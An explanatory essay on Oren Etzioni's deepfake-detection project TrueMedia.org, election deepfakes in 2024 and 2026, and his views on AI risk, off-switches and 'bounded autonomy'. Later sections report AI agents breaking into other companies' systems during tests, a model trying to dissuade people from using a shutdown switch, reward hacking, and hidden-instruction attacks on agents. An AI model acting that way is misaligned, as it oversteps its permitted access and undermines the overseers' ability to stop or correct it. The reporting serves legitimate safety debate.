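| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

The open-source detectors had been nearly perfect on older academic collections but did little better than guessing on this one. The AUC of DistilDIRE, which was partly Etzioni's work, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Chandra and colleagues report average drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their video scores imply a drop of about 41%.

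No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy either. This does not refute Etzioni's claim, because the table gives each detector's accuracy separately and TrueMedia.org combined them. But combining them could raise video accuracy from 78% to "well above 90%" only if they made largely different mistakes. People often submitted items because they could not judge for themselves, so the test may also be harder than ordinary use. The audio result is probably too high. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial detectors.

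Some weaknesses would be easy for a forger to exploit. Even after retraining on part of the new collection, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music. Video detectors were about 35% less accurate when the forger had altered something other than a face. Retraining helped overall, and the best open-source video and audio detectors came within three percentage points of the best commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues infer that the companies' advantage may lie mainly in their training data. If so, detectors need a steady supply of new fakes to stay useful, and TrueMedia.org's users provided one for less than a year.

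### Release, closure and revival

TrueMedia.org gave journalists and fact-checkers access to its deepfake detection tool in April 2024 and opened it to everyone in September. By then the organization had identified a fake image of Secret Service agents smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and fake audio on Russian state media in which a Ukrainian minister took credit for an attack on a Moscow concert hall. According to *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024), it had also found 41 accounts that posted 9,784 AI-made videos in 458 days and drew more than 380 million views.

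The service closed in January 2025. It had analysed more than 60,000 items, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of running it was part of the reason. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a company, but a for-profit business did not fit its charter, and he had conceived the project for 2024. Later that month the group published its detection models, web application and X bot code under a licence that allows commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). This lets others build on the work, but it also lets forgers test their fakes against the models. Etzioni had declined to explain the methods to Marketplace for fear of helping adversaries.

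GeekWire reported that Georgetown University has since taken over the project, with Etzioni as an informal adviser. TrueMedia now invites people to request access to a test version, and Camp.org still supports it.

There is much less evidence on Etzioni's second test, impact. He said that thousands of organisations had used the tool and that it had helped take down networks of fake news sites in Europe. Those figures measure use, but not how many voters saw a correction or whether it changed what they believed.

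### Whether the tsunami came

After the election, Etzioni conceded to GeekWire that "there wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." There had been plenty of deepfakes, but fewer than he expected.

Independent counts support him. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published an analysis of 78 election deepfakes from 2024, drawing on several fact-checkers' records. Among the falsehoods about the US election that the News Literacy Project documented, cheap fakes, made with ordinary editing or a misleading caption, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In the best-known American case, a robocall before the New Hampshire primary used a cloned Biden voice to ask people not to vote. According to the analysis, a cheap fake could have had much the same effect.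 These counts miss any deepfake good enough to fool the fact-checkers. Still, they suggest that Etzioni was right about the falling cost of forgery but wrong to expect a flood of deepfakes as a result. People who wanted to mislead voters already had easy ways to do it, and TrueMedia.org's detector did not look for most of them.

Etzioni had offered a different defence a month before the vote. He conceded to Standage that millions of fakes a day had not appeared, but thought the number of viewers mattered more than the number of fakes. Elon Musk had shared a fake video of Kamala Harris that drew tens of millions of views. Etzioni argued that even people who recognised it as fake might think less of her, because so much of an election is branding. This is plausible, but he had no measurement of the effect.

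His claim about Slovakia has the same problem. Shortly before the country's 2023 election, during a 48-hour quiet period, someone leaked a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing how to rig the vote. The candidate lost to a pro-Russian rival. Etzioni called this a "very clear example of very effective election interference", though he allowed that the recording might not have decided the result. The timing is suggestive, but other things also influenced voters, and he cited no evidence of how many people heard the recording, believed it or changed their vote because of it. In the same conversation, he said that quantitative social science is "even harder to believe in after it's done".

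By February 2026 Etzioni was more certain about the American election. He told an audience in Bellevue, Washington, that deepfakes had not significantly changed outcomes, according to GeekWire. "The last war, which was 2024, we won," he said. That gives the defenders too much credit, because he had said a year earlier that a large, concerted attack "did not materialize", and nobody knows how well the defences would have held against one.

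The forecast was wrong, but preparing may still have been sensible. Etzioni told Standage that he could not say whether the chance of serious interference was one in a thousand or 5%, but that people should be ready anyway. His critics had argued similarly about human-level AI in 2020, and he compared their reasoning to Pascal's wager.

### "Denial of democracy" and the 2026 midterms

At the Bellevue event, Etzioni also said he next expects a "denial of democracy attack". Thousands of AI agents would flood congressional, mayoral and school board races with coordinated fake media, faster than detection systems could handle. The phrase recalls the denial-of-service attack, in which a hacker sends a website so many requests that it stops working.

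TrueMedia.org's design shows why that would be hard to stop. Its stored answers saved time and money when many people submitted the same clip, but agents could give every voter a slightly different clip. Each would need a fresh analysis, and the human analysts could not keep up. Other researchers had described a similar threat in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025). The agents they defined have persistent identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, so they would not look like copies of one another.

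The November 2026 midterms had far more AI content than the 2024 elections, much of it from the campaigns themselves. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

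The ads do not seem to have worked. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat among the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence, though, because a candidate can lose votes to a fake and still win. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the ads.

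A foreign operation also targeted Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that by the next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. A deepfake detector might have caught the video, but not the chatbots' written answers.

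Iranian operatives came closer to creating the persistent identities that the swarm researchers describe. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world before OpenAI stopped them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also found that most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

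These operations used AI on a larger scale than those of 2024, but people directed them, and none was the automated flood that Etzioni predicted. Such an attack on school board races might take longer to be noticed, because few reporters cover those races.

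## What Etzioni has said about AGI and AI risk since ChatGPT

Etzioni built TrueMedia.org to deal with harm that people do with AI. His comments on whether AI itself might become dangerous are scattered across interviews and newspaper columns. They address three questions: how soon AGI may come, whether AI could escape human control, and what people should do about it.

### His position before ChatGPT

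In December 2014 Etzioni answered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by arguing that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes his argument that saying AI will start doing what it wants is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations. He added that AI programs could not yet pass a fourth-grade science test. Progress could make the remark about science tests outdated, but the calculator comparison was about the nature of AI.

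Etzioni tried to settle the question of timing with a survey. In March 2016 AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who have long records of important work in the field. AAAI asked when they thought "we" would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

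| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked them whether it was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among those who were not worried. They pointed out that the same figures would support a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not address his failure to ask the experts about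 a threat.

The fellows have not been wrong so far, since the first ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence. But we can learn little from the survey about timing beyond that, because the most popular answer fits an arrival in either 2045 or 2500.

Etzioni wanted oversight of AI rather than delay. UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016) describes a proposal he wrote with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Separate "guardian" systems would monitor AI systems in use and keep them within the law and ethical norms, much as supervisors and accountants oversee people. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a *New York Times* essay that The Community Voice reprinted, he wrote that any AI "must have an impregnable 'off switch.'" He opposed turning AI into weapons, and wanted regulators to address tangible effects, such as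 the safety of self-driving cars, instead of reining in the whole field. He also rejected a slowdown because he thought countries like China would overtake the United States.

The demand that every AI have an off-switch does not fit well with Etzioni's 2020 essay, in which he put off designing one until after a warning sign of AGI, which he called a "canary", had appeared.

### How soon AGI may come

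ChatGPT surprised Etzioni. In 2020 he had described AI programs as "idiots savants", brilliant at one narrow task. At the end of 2023 he told GeekWire that the biggest surprise was "the emergence of general tools", because developers had previously started from scratch with each new application. He didn't think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly and dramatically such tools would emerge, although "we all knew that it was coming".

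This was a substantial concession, because he had discounted AlphaZero in 2020 partly for its narrow scope, and such a program falls short of human-level intelligence mostly because it is narrow. But he did not conclude that AGI was close. He called the new systems' intelligence "somewhat limited but very real".

At a conference in Aspen earlier in 2023, he told the audience to beware of extrapolating, "particularly along an exponential", and said he did not believe that the exponential progress would continue, at least in the very short term (transcript in Technology Policy Institute, *AI: Separating Hype from Reality*, 2023). AI has since gone from holding conversations to choosing research experiments more efficiently than human experts, so his warning looks wrong in hindsight.

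His clearest statement about AGI comes from an interview in Turing Post's *How TrueMedia Fights the Battle Against Fake News* (2024). He called the term "ill-defined" and said that AI was "still very far from human-level intelligence". He pointed to an earlier article for his reasons, which refers to "the distant day when AI systems can formulate good questions". That is close to the canary about AI formulating its own learning problems, and seems to be the nearest he has come to revisiting the list. He also used the phrase "canary in the coal mine" in the interview, but about the fake Biden robocall, which he took as a sign that more political deepfakes were coming.

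Etzioni does not appear to have publicly revisited the four canaries, said whether chatbots have met the one about dialogue, or given a date or probability for AGI. In October 2026 he and the computer scientist Daniel Weld published *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era*, a glossary that includes P(doom), slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. He does not seem to have given his own estimate of P(doom).

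This makes his view hard to test. "Very far" can't be checked the way the canaries were meant to be, and without a date, it is compatible with almost any pace of progress.

### Whether AI could escape human control

At Aspen, Etzioni said that the most extreme alarm about AI assumes that it "becomes a being with its own will", and that he did not believe this. His position was essentially the same as in 2014, but he no longer compared AI to a calculator. He said that a calculator always does its job, whereas generative AI hallucinates and is much more surprising. He instead compared AI to a power saw or a modern car, which may be hard to control but has no plans. A self-driving car will make mistakes, he said, but it won't tell its passengers where to go. When the moderator suggested that generative AI had not really changed his views, he answered that it created "a new set of threats" but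 was still a tool with "very, very limited autonomy, if any".

When someone in the audience asked where the unpredictability comes from, Etzioni borrowed an answer from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. An ant walking along a beach traces a complicated path, but the ant is a simple creature reacting to the ground in front of it. Similarly, Etzioni said, a model's output depends entirely on its training data and its prompts.

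Simon's ant is a good argument against inferring a mind from surprising behaviour. It does not address Dafoe and Russell's worry, which was about a badly specified objective and not a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". A system could pursue a badly specified objective without having a mind.

By February 2026 AI systems had become more autonomous, and Etzioni's own startup was selling an agent that could operate a computer. At the event in Bellevue, he told GeekWire that agents were "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf", disagreeing with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had described AI as a new digital species. Etzioni also complained that "we haven't achieved artificial reliability", since an agent might save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

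He also worried about what agents could reach. He called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare" because the agents had access to private information on their users' machines while reading text that anybody could post. A stranger could hide instructions in that text, and an agent that followed them could do harm without having a will of its own.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

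In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Etzioni told the Aspen audience that a pause would accomplish nothing, except perhaps to give foreign competitors who ignored it a lead or to help Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, catch up. He thought the letter was vague and its value symbolic. He very probably did not sign it.

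The letter had tried to address the point about competitors by calling for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly. Later in the same conversation, Etzioni gave a reason to doubt that this was possible. He said that AI work happens "in a computer somewhere" and is much harder to track than uranium enrichment. His complaint about vagueness is less fair, because the letter also asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks that would help people trace AI-made content. Etzioni himself raised liability at Aspen and called for watermarking that December.

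The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Etzioni is not among the 50 signatories that the centre displays, and he does not seem to have commented on the statement.

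Etzioni's proposals in 2023 were close to those he had made in 2017. He thought governments should leave research relatively free, regulate particular applications, such as weapons that kill without a human decision, and work out who is responsible when a chatbot does harm. He was impatient with the safety principles that seven companies had voluntarily accepted at the White House. "I think they're lovely, lovely principles," he said. "Can we get to work now?"

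### "Murphy's Law of AI"

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Etzioni responded that August in a GeekWire column with what he calls the Murphy's Law of AI: "Anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong." In a longer version from 2018, he wrote that an AI given a goal will pursue it whether or not people like the implications. For example, a warehouse robot told to clear an obstruction might count the person in front of it as one. Etzioni writes that this doesn't take superintelligence, only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard".

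This is very close to the mechanism that Dafoe and Russell described to Etzioni ten years earlier. He accepts that capable systems will pursue badly specified goals in harmful ways, and that "the more capable AI gets, the more can go wrong", but he does not conclude, as they do, that the result might be human extinction.

AI researchers call the failure reward hacking, and many of them hope to fix it with better alignment. Etzioni thinks they can't rely on this. He argues that perfect alignment is unachievable and that the aim is incoherent, because nobody has settled what or whom AI should be aligned to. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's goal for 2026 was a model that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic trains it to follow. Etzioni objects that "'almost never' is not a safety property."

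His arithmetic is simple. If a model complies with its rules in a share *q* of its tasks and carries out *N* tasks, the expected number of violations is

*N*(1 − *q*).

At 99.9% compliance, there would be 1,000 violations per million tasks. Etzioni assumes millions of tasks a day, and therefore thousands of violations. Reducing the rate to one violation per million tasks would require 99.9999% compliance. This calculation treats all violations alike, though most might be trivial.

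Etzioni proposes "bounded autonomy": "Bound what an agent can touch rather than what it wants." People set the limits in advance, and software outside the model's control enforces them. He compares this to a household circuit breaker, which works regardless of what caused the surge. For example, an operator would give an agent no internet access rather than tell it that it has none. Etzioni admits that testers who restrict an agent cannot find out everything it can do.

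He presents the idea as the off-switch of 2017 developed into "a product category". However, a boundary is meant to prevent problems, whereas an off-switch stops a system after somebody has noticed one. A circuit breaker is attractive because it does not have to judge whether conduct is lawful and ethical, as the guardians of 2016 would have had to.

Etzioni answers two objections. One is that AI will talk people out of using the switch. He concedes that a model being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried something close to this, and that a person's vigilance stopped it rather than a technical barrier. He takes that as a reason to build better barriers. The other is that AI will act too fast for people to react. He replies that stock markets have circuit breakers that trip automatically. He also says that "AI is not God," arguing that both objections, in their extreme form, assume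 it is omnipotent.

To get past its boundaries, an agent only has to be better at finding gaps than engineers are at closing them, and the agents in the summer's tests had boundaries too. When a boundary fails, the only protection left is what the agent is trying to do. For example, Etzioni reports in his column that Anthropic's newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped by itself, though later than the company wanted. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Professor Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them otherwise, which is a reason to do that training.

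Alignment also matters within the limits on an agent's access, because a useful agent needs permission to do things that can cause harm. An agent that is allowed to send email can send a dishonest one, and access limits can't block dishonest emails while allowing honest ones.

Etzioni's own arithmetic shows why the two measures work better together. Suppose, for illustration, that a boundary stops 99% of attempted violations. A model that attempts 1,000 violations in a million tasks succeeds ten times. A badly aligned model that attempts a violation in one of every ten tasks makes 100,000 attempts and succeeds 1,000 times, as often as a model with 99.9% compliance would with no boundary. A capable agent looking for gaps would probably do more damage than this, because the boundary would be less effective against it.

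Etzioni is right that alignment cannot be the only safeguard, but he has not shown that people can do without it. His point about people who strip out a model's safety training, or run open models that never had any, doesn't support his case either, because those people will not install a boundary.

The column names three companies as evidence that the market is real: CodeIntegrity, Armadin and Certiv, a Seattle startup that raised $4.2 million for software that checks each action an agent takes against company policy. It does not say whether Etzioni has a financial interest in any of them. His positions at Madrona and the AI2 Incubator could give him an indirect stake in companies of this kind, but it is unclear whether he has one in these three.

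### The debate with Max Tegmark

Etzioni and Tegmark had appeared together as optimists on the Seattle radio station KUOW in September 2017. Etzioni said that people were really afraid of AI and shouldn't be, and Tegmark wanted people to pay more attention to its benefits. Both made an exception for AI weapons, especially in the hands of dictators.

Etzioni and Max Tegmark met again in a *New York Post* video, which Etzioni wrote about on 11 October in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* (2026). They disagreed about whether OpenAI's incident that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error. Etzioni presumably argued for human error, since he has consistently called AI a tool. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman had blamed rogue agents for his company's incident, while Anthropic had blamed its own on human error involving a partner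 in its tests.

The two explanations are compatible, because people can leave a gap and an agent can exploit it to reach its goal, as Murphy's Law would lead one to expect. But they imply different remedies. If only people are at fault, careful engineering should be enough. If the way agents pursue goals is also at fault, more capable agents will find gaps that careful engineers miss, and the case for restricting development gets stronger. A 2025 statement from Tegmark's institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

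They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, which is the core of bounded autonomy. They also agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work. Cappos's reason is that competition leaves companies with little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

That second agreement is a problem for Etzioni's older policy of regulating applications and leaving research alone. The summer's incidents happened during tests, so rules covering only finished products would not have applied to them. If companies cannot regulate themselves, someone else would have to limit how they test their models, and Etzioni does not appear to have said who.
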